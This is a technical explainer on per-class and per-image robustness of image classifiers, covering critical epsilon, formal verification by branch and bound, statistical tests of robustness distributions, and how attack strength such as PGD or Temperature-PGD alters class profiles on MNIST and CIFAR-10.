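# Measuring the robustness of image classifiers by class and by individual image

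## What a robustness profile measures

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat", "truck" or "stop sign". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts a network's parameters until its outputs match the labels on a large set of example images. Classifiers are usually judged by accuracy, the share of new images they label correctly. A classifier is robust if its labels stay correct when the images change slightly. Researchers usually report robustness as a single number, averaged over a test set. A robustness profile breaks that number down by class, by individual image, or both. This can reveal that a model with a respectable average fails on nearly every image of one class.

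### Logits, norms and adversarial examples

A network takes an image x as a list of pixel values, which here run from 0 to 1, so one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale is 1/255. The network computes a score, called a logit, for each of the K classes, written f₁(x) to f_K(x). The predicted class F(x) is the one with the highest logit. A correct prediction stays correct as long as the correct class's logit remains higher than every other class's.

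Small changes to the pixels can remove that lead. An adversarial example is an altered image, close to a correctly classified original, that the model misclassifies. Modas (2022) notes in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* that such changes are often imperceptible to people and can change the prediction to any class.

Defining "close" requires a measure of distance, and this literature mostly uses norms, which turn a list of pixel changes δ into a single length ‖δ‖. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Which of two changes is larger can depend on the norm. In a 28 by 28 greyscale image of a digit, changing every pixel by 0.1 has an ℓ∞ size of 0.1 and an ℓ2 size of 2.8, while turning a single pixel from black to white has a size of 1 in both.

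The best-known countermeasure is adversarial training. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters θ to lower the average loss, a number that grows as the outputs move away from the true labels. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst nearby version of each image instead:

minimise over θ: the average over images x of [ the maximum of loss(x + δ; θ) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

Adversarial training approximates the inner maximum with an attack, meaning a search for a misclassified image near a given one. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) proved that this training increased the robustness of a very small network for handwritten digits. The average distance to the nearest adversarial example, over 35 combinations of image and target class, rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy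 on unaltered images to some extent.

Most of the experiments use one of five collections of labelled images:

- MNIST: small greyscale images of the handwritten digits 0 to 9.
- CIFAR-10: colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes of animals and vehicles.
- CIFAR-100: photographs of the same size in 100 narrower classes.
- GTSRB: the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, photographs of 43 kinds of road sign.
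- ImageNet: full-sized photographs, in its common version (ImageNet-1k) in 1,000 classes.

### Critical ε, bounded from both sides

The basic quantity at the level of one image is the critical ε, written ε\*. For a model F and an image x that F correctly assigns to class c,

ε\*(x) = the largest ε such that F(x′) = c for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, state the condition in terms of logits. The smallest value of f_c(x′) − f_i(x′) must be positive over all images x′ within the radius and all wrong classes i. Other papers use "adversarial distance" or "minimum adversarial distortion" for the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which in theory is indistinguishably close to ε\*.

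Nobody can try every image within a radius, so researchers bound ε\* from above and below. A successful attack at distance d proves that ε\* is smaller than d. Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024) point out in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers* that this upper bound is guaranteed however loose it is. It can be very loose because many attacks make the largest change allowed, even when a fraction of that change would have flipped the label. Stopping as soon as the label flips gives a tighter bound. A failed attack proves nothing, since a better one may succeed. By the time Carlini and colleagues wrote, other researchers had already broken more than half of the defences in papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference.

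A verifier gives a lower bound on ε\*. It tries to prove that no misclassified image exists within a radius r, and a proof means that ε\* is at least r. Together, the two bounds give r ≤ ε\* < d. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) give an example with a proof of safety at 0.003 and an adversarial example at 0.005. They record 0.003 as the conservative answer, since the true value (0.0035, say) lies somewhere between the two. Repeating such queries at different radii narrows the range but takes considerable computing time.

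The width of the bracket varies a lot in practice. On an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, Carlini and colleagues could compute the exact minimum distance in some cases and compare a strong attack against it. Under ℓ∞, the attack came within about 12% of the minimum on average, but in many individual cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's distance. When the attack did badly on an image for one target class, it often did badly on that image for other targets too, because the search had started in the wrong direction. This is worse for a profile than evenly spread error, since an image can look unusually robust merely because the attack did badly on it.

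On larger MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Salman and colleagues compared an iterated attack with fast verifiers that analyze a simplified version of the network. The attack's upper bounds were consistently 1.5 to 5 times the verifiers' lower bounds. With gaps that wide, it may be unclear which of two images is more fragile. If one image's ε\* lies between 0.02 and 0.06 and another's between 0.03 and 0.09, either could be more fragile. The order is proven only when one image's upper bound is at or below the other's lower bound.

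### From single images to classes

Compute ε\* for many images and the values form a robustness distribution. Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, show how the usual measure falls out of it. Let P(ε\* < ε) be the share of images whose critical ε lies below ε, which is the cumulative distribution. Then

robust accuracy at ε = 1 − P(ε\* < ε).

Robust accuracy, the share of images that stay correctly classified under every change up to ε, is one point on a curve. If the curve is drawn only from images of one true class, that point gives class robust accuracy, which Bosman, Münz and colleagues call robust recall in *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*.

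An invented example shows how much the reading can hide. Suppose a model classifies five cats and five trucks correctly. In units of 1/255, the cats have critical ε of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 9, and the trucks 6, 7, 8, 8 and 9. At radius 4 only one cat survives, so cats score 20%, while trucks score 100%. The model's robust accuracy is 60%, a figure that describes neither class. Other radii give other pictures:

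| Radius (1/255) | Cats | Trucks | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% | 60% |
| 8 | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| 9 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Testing only at 1 or only at 9 would show no difference between the classes. The cat at 9 withstands three times as much change as the next most robust cat, but it would be ordinary among the trucks. Whether an image is an outlier therefore depends on its class, and a single cut-off for the whole test set would mostly separate cats from trucks.

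Real networks show the same dependence on radius. In the per-class study, Bosman and colleagues report two MNIST networks with robust accuracies of 94.8% and 93.9% at a radius of 0.012. At 0.04 the figures are 40.4% and 71.9%, so the network that was slightly ahead is now far behind. Siedel and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model that is robust to just below the chosen radius on every image scores 0%, the same as a model that is not robust at all.

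Averaging the critical ε avoids the choice of radius, but one large value can distort the mean. The cats' mean is 3.4, higher than the value for four of the five cats, because the fifth has a value of 9. Kielhöfer and colleagues prefer a low quantile, the radius below which only a small share of images (5%, for example) fails. When they assumed no shape for the distribution, their estimator needed at least 200 images to identify reliably the more robust of two networks. A comparison between classes may need a similar number of images for each class.

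### Any wrong class, or one in particular

So far, any wrong answer has counted as a failure. Bosman, Münz and colleagues call this one-to-any verification and compare it with one-to-one verification, which measures how far an image can change before the model could assign it to one named wrong class. The difference matters when some mistakes are more harmful than others. In their example, misreading a 130 km/h speed-limit sign as a stop sign is far more dangerous than misreading it as a 120 km/h sign.

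Let ε\*ⱼ(x) be the largest radius within which no change to x makes the model answer j. The overall limit ε\*(x) is the smallest ε\*ⱼ(x) over all wrong classes j, because reaching any one of them is an error. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) combines proven lower bounds in the same way. A large ε\*ⱼ(x) for one class doesn't guarantee that the model stays correct. For example, the model may not mistake the speed-limit sign for "stop" anywhere within a large radius, but a tiny change may make it answer "120".

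One-to-any robustness by class extends recall, the share of a class's images that the model labels correctly, to altered images. One-to-one robustness uses the same grid as a confusion matrix, with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, but fills it with distances instead of counts of predictions. Each row of a confusion matrix adds up to 100% of the class's images because an unaltered image gets exactly one prediction, but this need not hold for the shares of images that an attacker can move into each class within a given radius. The attacker may be able to turn the same cat into a dog and also into a deer, and that cat then counts in both columns.

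### What the numbers depend on

A robustness profile is specific to a combination of model and dataset. Bosman, Münz and colleagues found that, for the same source images from MNIST, one network could be more robust than another on one digit and less robust on a different digit. A claim such as "cats are fragile" therefore applies at most to cats in one dataset and to the models tested.

A robustness profile also depends on the norm. Kielhöfer and colleagues use ℓ∞ for convenience, because most verifiers support it, but a profile under ℓ2 may rank the images differently. A profile of critical ε concerns only the worst change within a radius. Average-case robustness, which concerns how often random noise alters the prediction, has its own methods.

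Images that the model misclassifies before any perturbation have, in effect, a critical ε of 0. Bosman, Münz and colleagues leave them out of the distributions but hold that robust accuracy and robust recall should count them. Robust accuracy in this report counts them as failures. Published figures are not always consistent about this. The 93.9% above seems to be a share of the correctly classified images only, since that network labelled 935 of the 1,000 sampled test images correctly. Over all 1,000 it would be about 88%, against about 92% for the other network, so the two would differ by more than four points instead of being nearly tied. The effect can be larger for individual classes, and leaving out the errors favours those the model already classifies poorly. The same network got 83 of its 100 test images of the digit 8 right, so its robust accuracy on that class could reach 100% if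 only those 83 counted, but at most 83% if every image did.

### Do norms measure the right thing?

A norm measures change in pixel values, which is not how people look at images. Modas treats the norm as a proxy for perceptibility, which is itself subjective. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (CVPR 2025), Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues illustrate the problem with an ImageNet photograph of a rose hip. Gaussian noise, motion blur and a shift in colour saturation each alter the photograph by an ℓ∞ distance of 240/255, close to the maximum possible, yet it still shows a rose hip. Another change of the same size turns it into a picture of something else. They call changes that preserve the true label safe and changes that alter it unsafe. No ℓ∞ radius separates the two here, because a radius of 240/255 requires a "robust" model to keep answering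 "rose hip" when the image no longer shows one, and a smaller radius excludes blur that would not trouble a human viewer.

The objection is weaker at small radii. A shift of 4/255 per pixel does not turn a cat into a truck, so a failure at that radius is a real failure. MNIST experiments, however, reach radii at which no model can be robust on images from two different classes. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, every image can be changed into the same uniform mid-grey square, and the model can give that square only one label.

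Muthukumar and colleagues propose a replacement, projected displacement, which measures how far a change moves an image towards training images of other classes. A change that moves the image halfway to one of the selected training images scores at least 1, which they treat as the threshold. The change that destroys the rose hip scores 3.16, the noise 0.82 and the saturation shift 0.38. The separation is imperfect, because motion blur scores 1.30 even though it leaves the label intact. In a wider test with 150 common corruptions on 5,000 ImageNet images, a threshold on projected displacement could allow most of the corruptions and still exclude unsafe changes, which was not possible with any ℓ∞ threshold. The measure also varies from image to image, so the same change can be harmless to one and serious for another. If that is right, a cat and a truck with equal critical ε may not be equally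 fragile in any sense that a person would recognise, and comparisons between classes have the same problem.

The choice of measure can also change how models rank. Muthukumar and colleagues retested six published ImageNet models at an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255, allowing only changes that also had a small projected displacement. Every score rose, as expected when fewer changes are permitted, but the order changed too. XCiT-L12, last under ℓ∞ alone with 4%, rose to 17% and overtook ViT-S-ConvStem, which went from 5% to 13%. The researchers obtained the new scores by running a standard ℓ∞ attack and adjusting its results to fit the added limit. An attack built for that limit could lower the scores, perhaps by different amounts for different models.

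## Exact distances from formal verification

For a fixed norm, an image's critical ε is a definite number, and on small networks a verifier can often find it to within a few thousandths. The proof covers every possible change within the radius, which testing cannot do. Verification is slow, however. Bosman, Berger and colleagues needed about three and a half processor hours per image, even for networks that read handwritten digits.

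### How a verifier answers one query

A query consists of a network, an image and a radius. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) lists three possible results: a proof that no change within the radius alters the label, an adversarial example, or no conclusion. A complete verifier always finds a proof or an adversarial example, given enough time and memory. An incomplete verifier is faster but may reach no conclusion even when the network is robust.

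The difficulty comes from the neurons, the units that make up a network's layers. In the networks that researchers usually verify, a neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If z keeps the same sign for every image within the radius, the neuron behaves like a linear function, which is easy to minimise over a range of inputs. A neuron is unstable if z is positive for some images within the radius and negative for others.

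Branch and bound handles unstable neurons by alternating between two steps. The bounding step replaces them with simpler functions and computes a lower bound on the correct class's lead over a wrong class. If the bound is positive, the wrong class cannot overtake the correct one. If it is negative, the network may still be robust, because the simplification can make the bound too low. The branching step then picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two cases, z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0, so that the neuron is linear in each. The verifier repeats both steps until it has proven every case robust or found an adversarial example.

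A toy network shows why splitting helps. Let δ be the change to a single pixel, anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1, and suppose the correct class leads by

0.15 − ReLU(δ) − ReLU(−δ).

Each ReLU can reach 0.1. Bounding them separately subtracts 0.1 twice and gives a lower bound of −0.05 on the lead, which is too loose to show that the label is safe. But the two ReLUs can't both reach 0.1 for the same δ. If δ ≥ 0, the second ReLU is 0 and the lead is at least 0.05. If δ ≤ 0, the first ReLU is 0 and the lead is also at least 0.05. The lead is positive in both cases, so the label is safe at radius 0.1.

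With n unstable neurons, there can be up to 2ⁿ cases. A larger radius makes more neurons unstable, so the same image becomes harder to verify. Bosman, Berger and colleagues found that the slowest queries were close to the critical ε. The correct class's lead can be close to zero there, so even a slightly pessimistic bound can't determine whether the image is robust.

A "proven" result can still be wrong, for two reasons. First, a verifier is software and can contain mistakes. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built networks whose robustness follows from their construction, some of them from paired neurons much like the two above. Their tests exposed several problems with numerical tolerances and a bug in popular verifiers. Such errors can go unnoticed because the correct answers to ordinary benchmarks aren't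 known in advance. According to Troxell and colleagues, the field's annual competition has settled numerical disagreements between verifiers by majority vote. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an edition with eight teams. Second, a proof may not apply to the network in use. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) distinguishes the theoretical network, which computes with exact real numbers, from the deployed one, which rounds at every step, and a proof about the first does not automatically hold for the second.

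### From queries to a critical ε

A proof of robustness at one radius also holds at all smaller radii, and an adversarial example found at one radius also lies within all larger radii. A verifier can therefore find ε\* by binary search, halving the range of possible radii with each query. But query times aren't known in advance, and one slow query holds up the whole search. Bosman, Berger and colleagues instead use k-binary search, which runs k queries on the same image in parallel and cancels any that another query's result has made redundant.

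Their grid for MNIST has 200 radii, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. Here is how a search with k = 2 might go for an invented image whose true critical ε is 0.052:

| Step | Queries running | What happens | Radii still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.133 and 0.267 | Adversarial example at 0.133, so the search cancels 0.267 | 0.001 to 0.131 |
| 2 | 0.045 and 0.089 | Proof at 0.045, while 0.089 keeps running | 0.047 to 0.131 |
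| 3 | 0.067 and 0.089 | Adversarial example at 0.067, so the search cancels 0.089 | 0.047 to 0.065 |
| 4 | 0.053 and 0.059 | Adversarial example at 0.053, so the search cancels 0.059 | 0.047 to 0.051 |
| 5 | 0.049 and 0.051 | Proof at 0.051, so the search cancels 0.049 | none |

The search started nine queries and finished five. It records the largest radius with a proof, 0.051, and the true value lies between 0.051 and 0.053.

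Each query has a time limit of one hour. Suppose the query at 0.051 reaches the limit and the one at 0.049 returns a proof. The search then records 0.049, and the gap between proof and adversarial example doubles from 0.002 to 0.004. A time-out at 0.089 would not affect the recorded value, because the result at 0.067 also settles that radius. Bosman, Berger and colleagues use the term "critical termination" for a time-out or crash that falls inside the final gap. They found 61 among 2,301 combinations of network and image. These failures always lower the recorded value, so a class whose images are harder to verify will look more fragile than it is.

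Running two queries at once cut the average wait per image from 2.7 to 1.9 hours but raised total processor time from 2.8 to 3.5 hours. With eight at once, the wait fell to 1.2 hours and processor time rose to 7.6 hours. In theory, k = 2 needs at most 11 queries if no more than one answer goes missing. The actual average was 11.8, because time-outs and memory failures were more common than that. Every value of k gave the same recorded radii, so the choice affects only the wait and the processor time.

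The team has released its software as a Python package, ADA Research Group's *VERification Of Neural Architectures (VERONA)*. It runs the search over many networks and images, for any wrong class or a particular one, and works with several verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and Oval-BaB. It can also use attacks instead of a verifier, which gives a similar-looking distribution, but without proofs.

### The distributions of 12 digit networks

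Bosman, Berger and colleagues applied the method to 12 ordinarily trained MNIST networks that are common in verification research, with test accuracies from 75.7% to 99.6%. For each network, they took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images and kept those that the network classified correctly. The mean critical ε on test images ranged from 0.027 to 0.068 across networks. An image's critical ε correlates between networks to varying degrees. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines how certified robustness can differ even between training runs that vary only in the random seed.

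They report that the critical ε values for 11 of the 12 networks are consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. If so, two numbers would describe a network's whole distribution, and a modest sample would be enough to predict what share of unseen images fail at any radius.

The evidence for the log-normal fit is a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical gap between the observed and log-normal cumulative curves. The test rejects the fit if a gap that large would be improbable under the log-normal distribution, usually meaning a probability below 5%. For 11 networks, the test did not reject the fit.

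Passing the test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with 100 images the standard test rejects only when the gap exceeds about 0.136. The curve can therefore be off by 13 percentage points at some radius and still pass. The test is also more lenient than its stated threshold implies if the curve was fitted to the same data, because fitting pulls the curve towards the points. Bosman, Berger and colleagues fitted their log-normal curves to the same 100 images and mention no adjustment for this. The Lilliefors test, which allows for fitting, would reject from a gap of about 0.09.

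In a larger sample, with 400 further training images for each of five networks, the test also no longer supported the log-normal shape. Bosman, Berger and colleagues attribute this to the test, which they consider too strict for large samples and for values on a grid. They have a point about the grid, since rounding every value down to the nearest step can by itself shift the curve by a few percentage points. But a test should reject the log-normal shape more often with more data if the true distribution is only roughly log-normal, and that seems the safest reading.

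A rough fit is probably good enough for describing the middle of the distribution, but less so for fragile images. These are in the low tail, where the cumulative curve is close to zero and the test can barely detect errors. If the fitted curve puts 2.5% of images below some radius and the true share is 5%, the gap is only 0.025, but the curve leaves out half of the fragile images.

The same caution applies to training and test images. Bosman, Berger and colleagues found no significant difference between the two for any of the 12 networks, and conclude that training images are enough to analyse a network's overall robustness. With about 100 images on each side, though, the test can detect only gaps of about 0.19 or more. The mean was lower on test images for ten networks and equal for the other two, which hints at a small difference, although these aren't 12 independent results because the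 networks saw nearly the same images. A later study by Bosman, Münz and colleagues, with up to 1,000 images on each side, found a significant difference for one of its three networks. When they compared training and test images digit by digit, at least seven of 30 comparisons were significant, where chance alone would produce one or two.

### Adversarial training and harder datasets

Bosman, Berger and colleagues then retrained some networks adversarially, using two attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the image in a single step, in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and is usually stronger.

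Adversarial training had a large effect on MNIST. In the network with the highest median robustness of the 12, the mean critical ε on test images rose from 0.073 to 0.223 with FGSM and 0.290 with PGD. Accuracy rose by a few percentage points with FGSM but fell from 94.1% to 78.2% with PGD. Critical ε increased across nearly the whole distribution, but much less for the least robust images than on average. The lowest value among the test images rose only from 0.005 to 0.007 with PGD, so at least one image still had a critical ε about one-fortieth of the mean.

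For both MNIST networks and both kinds of adversarial training, the test rejected a log-normal distribution of distances on test images. A method that assumes log-normality may therefore fail on models trained to be robust. Nobody has a firm explanation for why the distances are log-normal in ordinary networks but not in these.

Verification also became harder. For the least robust of the 12 networks, the number of time-outs rose from 3 to 209 after FGSM training and to 178 after PGD training. The gaps still stayed small on MNIST, but not on road signs (GTSRB) or colour photographs (CIFAR-10), as these results for test images show. All three networks are fully connected, meaning that every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. An image counts as unsolved if no query about it succeeded.

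| Dataset and training | Mean proven radius | Mean gap to an adversarial example | Images unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.031 | 0.002 | 0% |
| MNIST, PGD | 0.268 | 0.003 | 0% |
| GTSRB, ordinary | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0% |
| GTSRB, PGD | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.002 | 0.008 | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.006 | 0.023 | 62% |

In the MNIST rows, the gap is about one step of the grid, so the recorded values are close to exact. In the GTSRB rows, the gap is larger than the proven radius. An image with a proof at 0.015 and an adversarial example at 0.044 could rank almost anywhere. Bosman, Berger and colleagues left the CIFAR-10 networks out of their further analysis for this reason. They also chose not to replace the unsolved images with ones that were easier to verify, which would have skewed the sample.

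Results were worse for convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters and are more commonly used for photographs. On two of them trained for GTSRB, the proven radius was generally 0, probably more because of the verifier's limits than because the images were fragile. On one of the two networks, about 27% of all test images withstood a PGD attack at 4/255. A failed attack doesn't prove that an image is robust, but it would be odd if all of these images were as fragile as a radius of 0 suggests.

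### Differences between digits

The per-class study by Bosman, Münz and colleagues is the most thorough use of complete verification to compare classes. It covers three of the 12 MNIST networks, with 100 training and 100 test images of each digit. The grid again has steps of 0.002 but extends to 0.8. For about 2% of network-image pairs, time-outs or memory failures kept the search from narrowing ε\* to one step.

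The three include the pair of networks whose ranking reverses between the radii 0.012 and 0.04. A ranking of classes at one fixed radius could also reverse at another, so the study compares whole distributions of distances. For each network, it applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to every pair of digits.

Bosman, Münz and colleagues conclude that the distributions of different digits differ significantly, but their p-values don't show this for every pair. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if both digits had the same distribution. Comparing all 45 pairs of digits on three networks gives 135 p-values for test images, and 107 of them are below 0.05. The other 28 comparisons show no significant difference. For example, on the network with the higher score at 0.04, the digits 2 and 9 have a p-value of 0.68.

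If no two digits differed in robustness, 135 tests at the 5% level would still produce about seven significant results by chance. Bosman, Münz and colleagues judge each comparison at 5% and describe no correction for multiple tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which for 45 pairs gives about 0.0011. At least 82 of the 135 comparisons are still significant at that threshold. This supports the main finding that many digits differ in robustness on these networks, but not the stronger claim that every digit differs from every other.

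A small p-value also doesn't mean a large difference. The difference in class robust accuracy at a relevant radius may matter more to a user, but 100 images give only a rough estimate of it. A class robust accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so two digits measured at 45% and 55% could easily have the same true robust accuracy.

The second half of the study measures how far an image of a 9 can change before the network could mistake it for a specific other digit. Bosman, Münz and colleagues chose the 9 because earlier work suggested that its error rates vary most between target digits. Each image needs a separate search for each of the nine targets. An ordinary search takes three and a half processor hours, so nine would take more than 30 hours per image, which is one reason they limited this part to a single digit.

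Nine targets make 36 pairs per network. On test images, 92 of the 108 comparisons have a p-value below 0.05, so the distance from a 9 to a wrong answer usually depends on which wrong answer it is. The standard test assumes two independent samples, but these distances all come from the same images, so a test on the differences within each image would make better use of the data. On one network, the distances from 9 to 6 appear to fall into three separate clusters, for reasons that remain unexplained.

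### The robustness margin

Whole distributions are awkward to compare when someone just wants to choose a network. The low quantile that Kielhöfer and colleagues prefer for this purpose is the robustness margin. For a tolerated share σ of correctly classified images, it is the radius ε_σ with

P(ε\* < ε_σ) = σ.

With σ = 0.05, the margin is the 5% quantile of the robustness distribution. The user chooses a tolerable failure rate instead of a radius, a decision that Kielhöfer and colleagues consider more familiar.

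They estimate the quantile in two ways. One, which makes no assumption about the distribution's shape, sorts the critical ε values and uses the binomial distribution to work out which ranks enclose the quantile. For 200 images and σ = 0.05, a 95% interval runs from the 5th smallest value to the 17th. For 20 images, it runs from the smallest value to the 4th, so a single odd image can move one end of the interval.

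The other estimator assumes a log-normal distribution. If m is the median and s the standard deviation of the logarithms, the 5% quantile is

ε₀.₀₅ = m · exp(−1.645 · s).

A median of 0.05 and an s of 0.5 give 0.05 × exp(−0.82), or about 0.022. With an s of 0.25, the same median gives 0.033. This approach needs less data because every image helps to estimate m and s. In tests by Kielhöfer and colleagues, about 100 images were enough to reliably identify the more robust of two networks, half as many as were needed without the assumption.

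Those tests used three MNIST networks, all with ordinary training. The saving depends on the low tail having a log-normal shape, but the evidence for that shape is weakest there, and the distribution is not log-normal for adversarially trained MNIST networks. The log-normal shape is also uncertain for single classes, because the fits pooled all ten digits and a mixture of ten log-normal distributions with different medians is generally not log-normal. The estimator that doesn't assume this shape is therefore safer for class profiles.

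The margin has the same weakness as robust accuracy because it is also only one point on the curve. The two networks with robust accuracies of 94.8% and 93.9% at 0.012 both have a margin close to 0.012, since each can be made to misclassify about 5% of its images within that radius. Kielhöfer and colleagues therefore treat them as equally robust at σ = 0.05. At 0.04, however, their robust accuracies are 72% and 40%.

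### How far verification scales

At three and a half processor hours per image, verifying 200 images for each of ten digits takes about 7,000 hours per network. Verifying 200 images for each of the 43 classes in GTSRB would take about 30,000 hours, even if road signs were as easy to verify as digits.

Larger networks are the greater obstacle. Troxell and colleagues note that modern verifiers can handle networks with millions of parameters, but the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. One of the 12 MNIST networks has 2.9 million parameters but only about 3,000 neurons, and the search found a critical ε for every image. A small CIFAR-10 network in the same study has 123,000 parameters but 14,000 neurons, and 19% of the test images remained unsolved after ordinary training and 60% after FGSM training. Hardware limits explain part of this difficulty. Across the CIFAR-10 networks,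 which were run on graphics cards with 11 GB of memory, errors such as running out of memory outnumbered time-outs by more than 100 to 1. Larger cards would presumably solve more of these images, but the number of cases would still grow exponentially.

Building a class profile means verifying many similar images, so handling them together could save work. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) presents BaVerLy, a complete verifier that does this. BaVerLy analyses each image separately up to an intermediate layer, then continues with small groups of images for which the neurons behave similarly. It waits until that layer because images of one class become more alike deeper in a network. They differ too much to merge at the pixel level, where even the closest pair of MNIST test images is 0.33 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, far more than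 a typical radius. If the proof for a group succeeds, it covers every image in the group. If it fails, BaVerLy picks out a suspect image, examines it alone and continues with the rest.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, BaVerLy was 2.3 times as fast on average as verifying images one by one, and 4.1 times as fast at best. This helps when a profile takes weeks, but in the worst case each additional unstable neuron doubles the work, so a 2.3-fold speed-up offsets about one more neuron. BaVerLy also verifies images at one fixed radius. A search for critical ε would have to regroup the images as their radii diverge, which might reduce the speed-up.

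Related work has similar limits. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) studies how to reuse parts of a proof between queries about a single image, and leaves reuse across images to future work. *FocusBranch* (2026) applies branch and bound to a different kind of change, in which an attacker may alter a few pixels by any amount. It verified 99.8% of the candidate cases with three altered pixels and 86.6% with five. The experiments on the largest network and on the CIFAR-10 network tested at most three altered pixels.

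## Attacks and image corruptions measured class by class

Complete verification is difficult even for small photographs, so most of what researchers know about the robustness of individual classes comes from attacks. Attacks take far less computing time than proofs and work on large networks, so researchers can attack every image in a test set. A failed attack doesn't prove that an image is robust, so robust accuracy measured this way can be too high but never too low. The size of this error can differ between classes, which can distort a class profile.

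### Fixed-radius and minimum-norm attacks

A fixed-radius attack searches for a misclassified image within a given radius ε. The usual choice is PGD, which repeats one update to the pixel changes δ:

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x + δ), −ε, ε )

Each step moves every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss, then limits the pixel's total change to ε. A common setting for CIFAR-10 is ε = 0.031 (about 8/255), α = 0.003 and 20 steps. Twenty steps are enough to move a pixel by 0.06, roughly the full width of the allowed interval. After the attack, each image is either classified correctly or not, so the attack measures a class's robust accuracy only at that ε.

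PGD relies on the gradient, and many proposed defences turned out merely to disrupt gradients. As Shah, Visavadiya and Padala explain in *GF-Score* (2026), AutoAttack addresses this by combining complementary attacks. It runs four, one of which uses no gradients, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, ranks its entries using AutoAttack.

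A minimum-norm attack has no preset radius. It looks for the nearest misclassified image and returns a distance, which is an upper bound on that image's critical ε. DeepFool does this by treating the network as linear near the image. If the correct class leads class j by g_j(x), the lead would disappear at an ℓ2 distance of about

g_j(x) / ‖∇g_j(x)‖₂.

DeepFool estimates an image's distance to the boundary with another class by dividing the predicted class's logit lead over that class by the length of the lead's gradient. The class with the second-highest logit is therefore not always the nearest. For example, a lead of 0.4 with a gradient of length 1 gives a distance of 0.4, while a lead of 0.6 with a gradient of length 3 gives a distance of 0.2. DeepFool moves the image to the nearest estimated boundary, recalculates, and repeats until the predicted label changes.

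The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises a sum instead:

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(lead of the correct class, 0).

If c is too small, the image keeps its label, and if c is too large, δ is bigger than necessary. The attack therefore tries several values of c and keeps the smallest successful change. It is slower than DeepFool but usually finds shorter distances.

The resulting distances give class robust accuracy at every radius. However, the exact calculations on MNIST showed that the gap between these distances and the true minimum varies from image to image.

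### How a weak attack flatters a class

*Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest evidence that weak attacks distort a class profile. It reports the results of five attacks on four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. These are the results of three of the attacks on one of the networks, trained in the standard way with PGD. The transfer attack computes its changes on a different network and relies on them carrying over to this one. FGSM takes a single step.

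| Attack | All classes | Automobile | Dog | Cat | Highest minus lowest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 80.2% | 87.7% | 69.2% | 68.3% | 19.4 points |
| FGSM | 65.5% | 81.2% | 49.4% | 41.5% | 39.7 points |
| PGD, 20 steps | 52.1% | 71.6% | 38.6% | 25.3% | 46.3 points |

Cats and dogs look equally robust under the transfer attack but are 13 points apart under PGD. Tian and colleagues conclude that strengthening an attack hurts the vulnerable classes most, perhaps because more of their images lie near a decision boundary. Cats fit this pattern, losing 16 points between FGSM and PGD while automobiles lose 10. But dogs lose only 11 points, and ships, a robust class, lose 15.

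PGD can be too weak. Each step pushes the image towards every wrong class in proportion to the probability that the network assigns to it. If those probabilities are nearly even, the push is split among nine classes and has little effect. Tian and colleagues' Temperature-PGD therefore multiplies the logits by a constant before converting them to probabilities, which concentrates the push on the most probable wrong class.

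The effect was largest on a network whose probabilities are unusually even, trained with a method called HE. Its robust accuracy fell from 60.7% under PGD to 50.4% under Temperature-PGD. Automobiles lost 7.5 points, cats 17 and deer 25. Deer had seemed more robust than birds under PGD, at 48% against 41%, but scored lower under Temperature-PGD, at 23% against 33%. Under PGD, the HE network was also almost nine points ahead of the network in the table, but it fell slightly behind under Temperature-PGD, at 50.4% against 51.8%.

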